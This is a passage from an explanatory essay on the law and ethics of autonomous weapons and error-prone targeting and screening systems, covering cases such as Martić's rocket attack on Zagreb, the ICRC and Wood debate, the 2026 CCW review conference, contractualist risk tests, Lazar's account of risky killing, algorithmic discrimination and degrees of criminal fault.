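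Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected to machines that kill without acting for a reason, but accepted that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians might be better overall than an ordinary one. As a hypothetical example, suppose an army lays 100 mines on a path used by four villagers for every soldier, and everyone who uses the path steps on a mine. Ordinary mines would kill about 20 soldiers and 80 villagers. Mines that recognize every soldier and mistake only 2% of villagers for soldiers would kill about 93 soldiers and 7 villagers.

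The discriminating mines could lose this advantage in two ways. An army that trusted these mines might lay more of them, and if it laid about eleven times as many, it would kill as many villagers as before. The mines might also outlast the war. Once the soldiers have gone home, only villagers use the path, so every death is a mistake even though the error rate is still 2%. Any mine still in the ground will eventually explode under a villager, after about 50 crossings on average instead of at the first. A mine that switched itself off after a few weeks would largely solve this problem.

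A mine with software that recognizes soldiers would fit Article 51(4) much better than an ordinary mine, but the 1997 Convention would still ban it because a person sets it off. The ban may seem perverse, since it would keep a safer weapon from replacing a more dangerous one. A defender of the ban can answer that inspectors can easily check whether a mine is designed to react to people, but not whether its software recognizes soldiers as well as the manufacturer promises.

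### Rockets on Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and wounding more than 200. Each rocket scattered 288 bomblets. The launchers were about 50 kilometres away, near the limit of their range, where a rocket could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic, had ordered the attack.

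At the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, Martić's defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, such as the defence ministry. In 2007 the judges ruled this irrelevant. They found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets at that range, and that Martić knew what it would do in a densely populated city. Following an earlier case about the siege of Sarajevo, they accepted that a court can infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. They convicted him of attacking civilians, among other crimes, and he lost his appeal the next year.

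A commander's choice of an inaccurate weapon is stronger evidence that he meant to terrorize civilians if he could have chosen an accurate one. Suppose a court initially thinks a commander was equally likely to want to terrorize a city or to hit a barracks in it. If commanders who want to spread terror choose inaccurate rockets 80% of the time, and commanders aiming at barracks choose them 10% of the time, then his choosing them raises the probability that he wanted terror from 50% to 89%. But if he had only inaccurate rockets, both kinds of commander might fire them equally often, and his firing them would not be evidence of his aim. The evidence is also weak if he wrongly believed the rockets were accurate.

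The case against Martić relied on his own statements as well as the rocket. He had threatened to attack Zagreb, and after the shelling he said on the radio that he had personally ordered it in retaliation for a Croatian offensive. With that evidence, the conclusion that he was attacking civilians is convincing.

Without such evidence, anyone who draws the inference can mistake carelessness for malice. Someone who fires into a crowd to hit a thief may care far too little about bystanders without wanting to hit them. Courts have a practical reason to treat the two alike, because the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians but contains no general crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It would be more honest to prosecute the indiscriminate attack under its own name. The same is true of a deployer who uses a targeting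 system she knows is very inaccurate. Clauses (b) and (c) may already condemn what she did, even if she was not aiming at civilians.

The tribunal also specified the range. Firing the same rocket from closer at tanks in an empty valley might have been lawful, so the judgment gives some support to the view that the law restricts how armies use weapons more than it restricts the weapons themselves.

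### A bomb or a drone

Lawyers now disagree about whether autonomous weapons can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. According to a summary by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* held that fully autonomous robots would be "incapable" of meeting the law's standards. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) is somewhat more cautious, expressing "serious doubts" about whether such weapons could make that distinction.

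Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, replies that the law requires people, not weapons, to distinguish civilians from combatants. A rifle can't make that distinction either. Soldiers have to know what a weapon does badly and avoid using it where that would matter. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a digger for a tank might be lawful in a desert but unlawful next to a building site.

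His best argument rests on an imagined attack on an enemy command centre in a city. Besides soldiers, the building holds between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The centre is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can use a precision-guided bomb or an autonomous drone with a gun. The bomb will kill everyone inside and might damage the office block next door. The drone recognizes uniforms reliably, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. It will kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians.

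Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too, since the attacker directs both at the same military objective and the drone kills fewer civilians. Article 57 would even require the attacker to use the drone. A ban on the drone would expose the cleaners and secretaries to the bomb instead, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants the ban in order to protect civilians.

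One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is in the building, while the drone selects her and shoots her, so she is a mistaken target rather than a side effect. Wood answers that only a person can break the law, so any breach must lie in what the attacker did. The attacker sent a weapon against a command centre knowing that some civilians would die, as he would have done with the bomb. On Wood's view, the drone cannot commit a further attack, because it only carries out a process that the attacker started.

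The ICRC agrees that a human launches every attack and must answer for it. But it counts each time the weapon selects and strikes someone as a separate attack, which begins when the user activates the weapon. The user must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful. On this view, Wood's attacker makes a separate attack on each person the drone shoots, including at least three civilians, whereas Wood counts a single attack on a building.

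The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open how to count them. Wood's way of counting is plausible when a single objective contains all the mistakes, but it would be much less plausible for drones that attacked anyone the screening system flagged in a population of a million. The army would have to say that its objective was the enemy, wherever the software found him. That is hardly a specific military objective, and if it were one, an army could describe any number of mistaken killings as incidental to a single attack. Wood himself warns that an autonomous weapon without limits on time and place could put large areas in grave danger. If human operators fire on the people the system flags, the counting problem does not arise, because each operator is plainly attacking a particular person and must first do everything feasible to verify who that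 person is.

Under the ICRC's rule, an attack is indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles nearby could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood thinks a similar attack on tanks may be lawful if destroying them is vital, no better weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. In a valley with 50 tanks and one tractor, a weapon with a 5% chance of mistaking a tractor for a tank would pose a smaller risk than any army accepts when it fires thousands of shells. In a valley with 50 tractors and one tank, the same weapon can be expected to hit two or three tractors, and calling the attack indiscriminate seems right. The ICRC's rule works best if "reasonably be expected" excludes remote chances like that of hitting the single tractor.

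### Surrender and doubt

The ICRC accepts some autonomous weapons within limits, such as the automatic guns that navies have long used to shoot down incoming missiles. It wants a treaty that would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Human Rights Watch similarly wants a ban on systems that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control.

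The argument about people starts from how quickly their legal status can change. A soldier becomes protected the moment he is badly wounded and can't defend himself, or clearly shows that he is surrendering. The person who activated the weapon an hour earlier could not have known that this would happen. States have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, some, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

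Wood answers that the law protects people who surrender clearly, so attackers don't have to guess anyone's intentions. Machines can learn to recognize raised hands and dropped weapons, and some already do. He also relies on the Rendulic rule, under which courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 to slow a Soviet advance. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge, even though the danger was smaller than he had believed. By the same standard, an infantryman who can see that an enemy is unconscious must spare him, but a pilot strafing the same trench may have no way of knowing.

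This is fair to the pilot, but it could reward an army for choosing weapons with poor sensors. Wood's approach limits that danger by also requiring commanders to choose the least harmful feasible weapon and to take more care as sensors improve. The small drone in his example flies from room to room, so it is closer to the infantryman than to the pilot. If it shoots a secretary who is holding up her hands, its user can't defend the shooting just by saying that a bomb would have killed her too.

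Civilians who join in the fighting are even harder to classify, because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. Soldiers may attack him if he is taking the weapons to the enemy, but not if he means to sell them, and a camera cannot show which he intends. Human Rights Watch (2014) likewise argued that when fighters blend in with civilians, telling them apart depends on understanding what people intend.

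Wood concedes that software will miss some of this, such as a lookout with a mobile phone. He proposes that the weapon treat everyone as a civilian until it detects something unmistakable, such as a man firing at its own side. A weapon programmed that way would kill few civilians but let many fighters escape, the same trade-off that made the screening system's strict setting safer. The proposal is sound within limits, but an army has to accept the lost targets, and its commander will always be under pressure to loosen the rule.

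The ICRC's argument about opaque systems is stronger. If users cannot predict what will trigger a weapon, using it amounts to "blind firing", however good their intentions. The weapon then falls under clause (b) or (c), and if this is true of all its normal uses, it is unlawful in itself. The ICRC thinks this probably applies to weapons that go on learning after release, and to swarms whose behaviour emerges from many machines reacting to each other.

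Wood replies that a system needs only to be predictable enough for the mission. He is right that an army need not understand every calculation inside a weapon. Gunners also work with probabilities, since they know how widely shells scatter but not where each one will land. If the army has reliably measured the screening system's false positive rate, firing on the people it flags is not blind, though it may be wrong for other reasons. But the measurement has to hold where the army uses the system. If the rate is 1% in trials but 10% in a new city where farmers carry tools missing from the software's data, the army would expect 9,990 false positives among the 999,000 people it should spare, and get 99,900. An enemy who tries to fool the software makes such failures more likely. An army that cannot tell whether its figures still apply is close to firing blindly, even if its tests were excellent.

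### Lawful but wrong

Suppose the attack on the command centre meets every requirement of the Protocol, but the army carrying it out has invaded a peaceful neighbour to seize its oil. The law of war applies equally to both sides, so the attack is lawful. In his work on the ethics of killing in war, Jeff McMahan argues that it is still wrong. The defenders keep their right not to be killed, because people do not lose it by resisting an unjust attack. Destroying their headquarters gives the invaders a military advantage, but morally it is a further harm, and it cannot justify the deaths of the cleaners.

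In McMahan's view, the law can have good reason to let both sides fight, even though it is morally wrong for the unjust side to do so. If the law allowed only the just side to fight, nearly every army would claim that permission, because nearly every army believes its cause is just. Soldiers who expected punishment merely for fighting would also have less reason to spare civilians.

This limits what an army proves by showing that a targeting system is lawful. Even in a just war, a civilian whom a drone mistakes for a fighter may have a moral complaint about a lawful strike, because she has done nothing to make herself liable to attack. Wood acknowledges that autonomous weapons raise legitimate ethical worries. The ICRC describes serious ethical concerns about using machines to target people but leaves them out of its legal analysis.

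### The 2026 review conference

Human Rights Watch told diplomats in 2014 that new law would be the best solution, and the ICRC also wants a treaty. Both think many autonomous weapons could not comply with existing law, but lawyers like Wood read that law differently on some points, which a treaty would settle. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would outlaw the drone in Wood's example even where a bomb remained lawful.

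The best opportunity of 2026 to regulate autonomous weapons was a conference in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to the legal news service Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

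The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, describes how the text changed overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

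Under the agreed text, a group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Existing law stays in force, so indiscriminate attacks remain illegal whatever weapon an army uses. But any party, including Russia and the United States, can still block binding rules in 2028.

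Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it outside the Convention. When the Convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada and other governments negotiated a ban elsewhere within two years. Most states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not, and five of Russia's neighbours have since decided to leave.

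## Imposing a known rate of error on other people

The law of war sets no percentage for acceptable doubt about a target, but a deployer who has tested her system knows how often its flags are wrong. She might have called each wrong flag an accident before the test, but if she uses the system afterwards, she is adopting a policy with an expected number of victims. At the loose setting in the worked example, that number is 9,990 for every million people screened. Banks and police forces are in the same position as armies, though their mistakes usually do less harm.

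### The problem of paralysis

Hardly anyone could obey the simplest rule, which is that nobody may impose a risk on other people without their consent. A woman who drives to work puts every pedestrian on her route at some small risk without asking any of them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this the "problem of paralysis".

Imposing a known rate of error on other people is especially awkward for contractualists like Scanlon, because they do not let many small benefits add up to outweigh one grave loss. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) that if they judged ordinary risky conduct this way, their principles "would rule out all action". She thinks any workable rule must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. Contractualists also cannot set risk aside as a special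 case. Fried points out, in a passage quoted in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), that even someone who aims a gun at your head and fires is not certain to hurt you, since the gun might misfire.

In *Risky Killing* (2017), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a common justification for imposing risk, which is that people may impose some risks on each other as part of a fair arrangement if they take proper care. Drivers, for example, must have a licence, be fit to drive and maintain their cars, and on those terms everyone would accept the risk if asked. A bank's customers have a similar arrangement, because the filter that might freeze their accounts also protects their money. People living under an army's drones usually have no such arrangement, because they bear the risk of a mistaken strike while the benefit may go entirely to people in another country.

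### One death in a million

Contractualists have two ways of comparing people's complaints about a risk. Suppose a town of a million people can add a chemical to its water that will spare everyone a week of flu but gives each resident a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. In a second version, doctors know that the chemical will kill one resident, Ann, and nobody else. Let a death count as a loss of 1,000,000 units of wellbeing and a week of flu as a loss of 3.

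The *ex ante* test is based on each person's prospects before the event. If the residents share the risk, each has an expected loss of 1 unit and an expected gain of about 3, so they can all expect to benefit and nobody can reasonably object. If the victim is Ann, her expected loss is 1,000,000 units, while nobody else has more than 3 at stake.

The *ex post* test is based on how people end up. Someone who dies from the chemical has lost 1,000,000 units, whether or not anyone could have identified her beforehand, and no neighbour who avoided the flu has gained anything comparable.

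| | Strongest complaint if the town adds the chemical | Strongest complaint if it does not | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante*, shared risk | None, since everyone expects to gain | About 2 | Add it |
| *Ex ante*, Ann | 1,000,000 | 3 | Do not add it |
| *Ex post*, shared risk | 1,000,000 | 3 | Do not add it |
| *Ex post*, Ann | 1,000,000 | 3 | Do not add it |

If each resident's reaction is independent of the others', there is about a 37% chance that nobody will die. A supporter of the *ex post* test could therefore discount the victim's complaint to 63%, but that leaves 630,000, which is still far more than 3. The same reasoning would also rule out driving, because with enough drivers somebody will almost certainly die, and nobody else's shorter journey matters as much as that person's life. The *ex post* test therefore risks bringing back the paralysis that the *ex ante* test avoids.

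### Frick's defence of the *ex ante* test

T. M. Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since changed his position and credits the philosopher Johann Frick, whose main example is a choice between two vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

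Frick asks what we would choose for one of these children if we cared only about her. Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the second 9.99, so we should give her the second. Every other child is in the same position, so the second vaccine is best for each of them. If a child then dies, we can truthfully tell her parents that we did what was best for her on the information we had. Under the *ex post* test, we would instead have to give the first vaccine, which would paralyse a leg in each of the million children.

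A third vaccine would also save 999,000 children, but it is certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors can already name. Frick would reject it, because we could not tell those children that it was ever in their interest. He thinks the *ex post* test overlooks the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing who will die.

The *ex ante* test can favour saving one person even when more people can be expected to die as a result. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. The *ex ante* test favours Jones, because certain death gives him a stronger claim than any one miner has to a two-point reduction in risk. With 1,000 other miners it still favours Jones, although about 20 more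 of them can be expected to die. Frick admits that this goes too far at some point, and that contractualists would then also need to appeal to a principle about people's wellbeing in general. Rüger answers that supporters of the *ex post* test could appeal to the same principle.

### A victim nobody can see

Rüger's main objection is that the *ex ante* test gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You can see Zeta in the only box made of ordinary glass. You must let the villain fire either at Zeta or at the other 25. The shot would kill Zeta. If he fires at the others instead, flying glass will disfigure them slightly but permanently, reducing each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists agree that you should save Zeta.

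Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the villain fires at that box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, so each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62. If he fires at the others, those prospects are worth about 9.52. Under the *ex ante* test, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this acceptable, when the same person would die to spare the others the same minor injuries. Under the same test, with only 15 hostages, you should save the person in the weak box, although the possible injuries are the same.

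Frick can answer that each hostage, not knowing which box was weak, would want you to choose the better odds. That is a good answer if nobody can look inside the boxes, but a bad one if you could look and preferred not to. Frick says that a vaccine that will fail in unidentified children may be justifiable if identifying them would be very expensive, which suggests that we ought to identify them if doing so is cheap.

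A deployer is often in the second position. When she switches on the screening system, each innocent person has about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged. Once the system has run, she has a list of names, and the low risk each innocent person faced beforehand is no longer a good reason to act on the list without checking it. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes considering both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under. This seems better than using either test alone, though it leaves open how much weight each should have.

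The tests often give the same result for a bank's fraud filter. If a freeze costs an honest customer $50, a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of 50 cents, and she benefits on average if the filter saves her more than that in fraud. If the freeze costs $2,000, the filter has to save her more than $20. The filter can also pass the *ex post* test, because a customer who lost $5,000 to fraud without it would have a stronger complaint than one who lost $2,000 to a freeze.

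The *ex ante* and *ex post* tests can give opposite results for an army. Suppose the 950 combatants it would kill at the loose setting would otherwise kill 20,000 of the army's 50 million citizens. Each citizen faces a 0.04% risk from the combatants, while each innocent person under the drones faces a 1% risk from the army. The *ex ante* test forbids the strikes, because the people under the drones have the stronger complaint. The *ex post* test compares deaths with deaths. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so the *ex post* test could permit killing 9,990 innocent people to save 20,000, at least if killing were no worse than letting die. An army therefore cannot claim that its policy is justifiable to everyone just by choosing the test that permits it.

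### Lazar on riskier killings

In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War*, Lazar (2015) asks how bad a wrongful killing is once it has happened, whereas contractualists ask whether a policy is permissible. He argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. Since civilians are nearly always more likely than soldiers to be innocent, on his view killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers.

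Lazar's companion paper gives an example. A demolition worker, Allie, hears on the radio that a sniper in her building is shooting people at a rally. Through a telescope she sees a man apparently aiming a rifle, puts the chance that he is innocent at 1%, and blows up the building. The man was actually holding a camera with a long lens. In another version, the radio does not say where the shots are coming from, and Allie sees the man only dimly. She thinks he is 80% likely to be innocent, and kills him anyway. Lazar thinks the second killing is worse even in light of all the facts, because one of those facts is how great a risk Allie took. Someone who considered only whether the man was in fact innocent would find the two killings equally wrong.

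His first reason is that taking the greater risk shows less respect for the victim. The odds people accept show roughly how much they value something. At the loose setting, a deployer who orders a strike on every flag kills about 10.5 innocent people for each combatant, so she must think killing one combatant is worth at least that many innocent lives. His other reason is security, by which he means being safe from wrongful harm without depending on luck. Someone willing to kill at an 80% chance of innocence leaves people more dependent on luck than someone who stops at 1%.

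Lazar illustrates the effect with numbers, which he calls an artificial device. Killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 100 if you are certain he is innocent, and 50 if you are certain he has made himself liable to be killed. Between those points, the disvalue falls in a straight line as your confidence that he is liable rises. The table applies this to the worked example, counting a killing with a disvalue of 100 as one full wrong.

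| | Innocent people killed | Chance that a person struck is innocent | Weight of each such killing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting | 9,990 | 91% | 0.96 | 9,556 |
| Strict setting | 999 | 59% | 0.79 | 793 |
| Strict setting with a check | 100 | 13% | 0.57 | 57 |

When 91% of flags are errors, each wrongful killing is nearly as bad as killing someone known to be innocent, even if the army had no wish to kill anyone innocent. Checking the flags means that fewer innocent people die and that each of those deaths is a less serious wrong. Lazar suspects that wrongness actually rises faster as innocence becomes more likely, which would widen the gap between the settings.

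Critics may say that the risk Allie took affects only how much we should blame her. Lazar replies that an act can be wrong even when the person who did it is blameless. If someone had secretly drugged Allie so that she became reckless, she would probably be blameless, but she would still have treated the man's life as if it had little value. Scanlon would probably count this disrespect as part of the meaning of her act. The argument from security is harder for these critics to explain as a matter of blame alone, because it concerns something the victim loses.

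Tadros (2018), a critic of Lazar, agrees with him in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that an unjustified intentional killing is worse the likelier it was that the victim was not liable to be killed. The chance that the victim was a real attacker could have helped to justify the killing, and someone who shoots a person they mistake for an attacker did not plan to kill an innocent person. But Tadros denies that a murderer does less wrong because he is a bad shot who was likely to miss, since he was still trying to kill.

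Lazar's principle, as stated in the 2017 paper, uses the probability that the killer sincerely assigns. A deployer who never tested her system and honestly trusts it would therefore do a lesser wrong than one who measured its errors and deployed it anyway, and it would be strange to reward her for not testing. A version from Lazar's book *Sparing Civilians*, which Benbaji (2018) quotes in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, avoids this by using the killer's evidence when negligence caused the mistaken belief.

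The seriousness of the wrong also depends on whether the probability applies to one strike or to the whole policy. Lazar imagines a building that is 80% likely to be occupied by one of ten people. Each has only an 8% chance of being inside, but Lazar thinks whoever is killed is wronged as seriously as if no one else could have been there. A deployer therefore cannot make killings less serious by spreading the risk over a large population. But the probability over a whole campaign would be practically 100% even with the analysts' check, so an army would get no credit for checking. Applying the probability to each strike makes more sense, though Lazar says he has no settled view on how far the risk should be tied to a particular victim.

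Benbaji objects that the principle protects civilians too weakly. Under the law of war, soldiers must kill ten enemy combatants rather than intentionally kill one civilian, even if either would achieve the same aim. Lazar shows that the civilian's death would be worse than one soldier's, but not that it would be worse than ten soldiers' deaths. An alternative is to set a fixed limit, such as requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that a target is liable, but Lazar's *In dubious battle* rejects this. If reasonable doubt began at a 5% chance of innocence, such a limit would forbid the strikes at every setting in the table, including the one with a check.

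### Who bears the errors

So far every innocent person has had the same 1% chance of a false flag. Real systems often make more mistakes about some groups than others, even if nobody intends it. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, calls such a system indirectly discriminatory if it ignores group membership but uses information correlated with it in a way that disadvantages the group and is in some respect morally bad. For example, a fraud filter that looks for transfers abroad may stop payments by honest migrants more often than payments by other honest customers.

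Computer scientists often require some kind of parity between groups, such as equal shares of people flagged, equal accuracy or an equal mix of errors. Thomsen argues that none of these matters in itself. Suppose software that diagnoses tumours is right 99% of the time for one group and 95% for another, and nobody can improve the lower figure. The hospital could equalise the two by misdiagnosing more people in the first group, but that would help nobody, so he concludes that the inequality alone gives no reason to do it.

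Thomsen thinks group discrimination of this kind is bad when and because it causes harm. If better training would reduce errors for one group without making the other worse off, the people misdiagnosed suffer an avoidable harm. If no better system is possible, he thinks the unequal accuracy does not itself harm them. But he adds in a footnote that a system does cause harm if people could do better without it. This matters more to those who deploy a system than to those who design it. A police force can leave its cameras switched off, though a hospital may have no other way to diagnose a tumour.

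Sometimes retraining only moves errors from one group to another. Thomsen argues that this can still matter, because the same error can hurt some people more than others. Suppose a bank cannot avoid 100 false freezes, and a freeze costs a customer with savings $50 and a customer without savings $500. If the freezes fall equally on the two groups, they cost $27,500 in total. If 80 fall on customers with savings, they cost $14,000. Unequal treatment can also spread stigma and distrust, which harm even those members of a group whom the system never flagged.

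Group discrimination can be hard to detect, as London's police cameras show. In 2024–25 they scanned 3.1 million faces and produced ten false matches, eight of them for people from ethnic minorities. If half of the scanned faces belonged to minorities, that is about five false matches per million minority faces, compared with 1.3 per million for everyone else. Even if the software were equally accurate for both groups, chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about 5% of the time, or about 17% of the time if 60% of the faces belonged to minorities. So the result might reflect the software, where police put the cameras, or luck.

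Officers' checks kept the harm small in London, but not in Kimberlee Williams's case. When a police force acts on matches without checking them, a small difference in error rates leads to a much larger difference in harm.

### What different base rates force

Some gaps in error rates have a mathematical cause. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the system's precision (the share of its flags that are right) and *m* the share of true cases it misses. Then the group's false positive rate *f* is

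$$f=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation in one of the proofs that Thomsen cites. Suppose a fraud filter has 80% precision and misses 20% of true cases in each of two groups of 10,000 people. The base rate of fraud is 10% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| True cases flagged | 800 | 2,400 |
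| False positives | 200 | 600 |
| Honest people | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

In both groups, four in five flags are correct, and the filter catches the same share of fraudsters. Yet an honest member of group B is almost four times as likely to be falsely flagged as an honest member of group A. If the designer could equalize the false positive rates at 2.2% without missing more fraud, precision in group B would rise to about 94%. Only about one flag in sixteen would then be wrong in group B, compared with one in five in group A. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no filter can equalize precision, the false positive rate and the share of fraudsters caught across both groups.

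A higher false positive rate in one group does not prove that the designer or anyone else was prejudiced or careless, and a critic who demands equality on every measure is asking for something impossible.

The formula is a much weaker excuse if the base rates are doubtful. Thomsen notes that police who patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will record more crime there. If the two groups committed fraud equally often, and investigators had simply looked harder at group B, the recorded rates of 10% and 30% would justify nothing.

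It also doesn't determine how large the gap is. If the filter had a precision of 95% and missed only 5% of true cases, the false positive rates would be about 0.6% for Group A and 2.1% for Group B. Group B's rate would still be almost four times as high, but far fewer honest people would be harmed. The deployer can get a similar result without changing the software. If a reviewer cleared nine in ten of the false flags before the bank froze any accounts, 80 honest people would lose access to their money instead of 800.

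## Recklessness, negligence and blameless mistakes

Some deployers know how often their system goes wrong and use it anyway. Others never ask, and a few ask every sensible question but get false answers. Even if each harms the same number of people, most of us would not blame them equally.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, defines four kinds of criminal fault. People cause a harm purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that these run from most to least culpable. Recklessness and negligence both require a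 gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small slip that might support a claim for damages would not support a conviction.

### Five commanders with the same system

Suppose five armies buy the screening system from the worked example, run it at the loose setting and strike everyone it flags. Each kills 950 combatants and 9,990 other people. Their commanders differ only in what they wanted, knew and checked.

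| Commander | What the commander knew and checked | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agnes | Wanted the civilians dead, and chose the system because its errors would hide the killings | Purpose |
| Bruno | Read a trial report showing that nine flags in ten would be wrong, regretted it and went ahead | Knowledge |
| Clara | Heard from technicians that the trial had gone badly, and did not ask for the figures | Recklessness |
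| David | Read that the system catches 95% of targets, took this to mean that 95% of its flags are right, and checked nothing | Negligence |
| Elena | Paid for an independent trial, which found almost no errors because the supplier had secretly given the testers a better version | None |

Anyone who forgets the base rate could easily make David's mistake. But a careful person about to order 10,940 strikes would have asked what share of the flags were right.

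Elena was as wrong about the system as David, but she has a good excuse. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn give the similar case of someone who sweetens a cup of tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. Elena's excuse lasts only until reports of dead civilians start to arrive, and if she ignores them, she becomes like Clara.

The scale does not capture everything that matters about these people. Clara worried about the civilians and took a chance. If David never thought about them because he does not care whether they live, his attitude may be worse than hers, yet he counts as merely negligent.

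### Blame for what never crossed someone's mind

David is also the hardest of the five for philosophers to judge. People can blame Clara for deciding to run a risk, but David never made such a decision, because it never occurred to him that the flags might be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out a well-known argument for excusing people who cause harm through ignorance. John, who works at a gym, presses a button that he takes for a light switch. It starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John is to blame, he must be to blame for not knowing what the button did. But people cannot decide at will what to believe, so any fault must lie in something he did earlier, such as throwing away the instruction booklet. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an earlier act that leaves someone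 ignorant in this way a "benighting act".

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen extend the argument to earlier choices. If John did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, he was also ignorant when he threw it away, and he is to blame for that ignorance only if it resulted from a still earlier fault. So John is to blame only if the chain of faults began when he knowingly did wrong. Such moments are probably rare, and other people can seldom tell whether one occurred. If the argument works, much of the blame people direct at ignorant wrongdoers is unjustified.

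Suppose David skipped a briefing on error rates. If he knew he ought to attend, he is to blame for skipping it and, on this view, for the deaths that followed, though Smith has questioned whether blame carries over in this way. If he honestly thought the briefing was about paperwork, he is blameless unless some earlier fault explains that mistake.

Fairness is the best reason to accept this view. Rosen thinks it unfair to blame someone who blamelessly believes that there is no compelling moral reason against what he is doing. Neil Levy adds that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could have worked out from what they already believed. David took hundreds of things on trust that week and saw no reason to check the error rate in particular. He could have happened to check it, but people do not usually deserve blame for bad luck.

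George Sher replies with a case that seems to involve no earlier fault. Alessandra drives to her children's school on a very hot day and leaves the family dog in the van, because collecting the children never takes long. This time a dispute at the school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, it is unconscious from the heat. She had no ill will towards the dog, she could not have predicted the dispute, and leaving a dog for a couple of minutes does not seem wrong. Most people still think she is to blame. Sher concludes that someone can be blameworthy without being aware of doing wrong, if they should have been aware of it and could have been, given their evidence and abilities.

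Critics doubt that Alessandra had enough control over her memory to deserve blame. Rudy answers in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that their view relies on too narrow an idea of control. On his account, people control whether they remember something if they are capable of remembering it and nothing serious gets in the way.

Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that the suffering dog misleads us into imagining that Alessandra did not care. But Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary people assign responsibility in such cases mainly by whether the person had a fair opportunity to remember, and much less by how much they cared. This is evidence that people do not make this mistake, though they could still be wrong about Alessandra.

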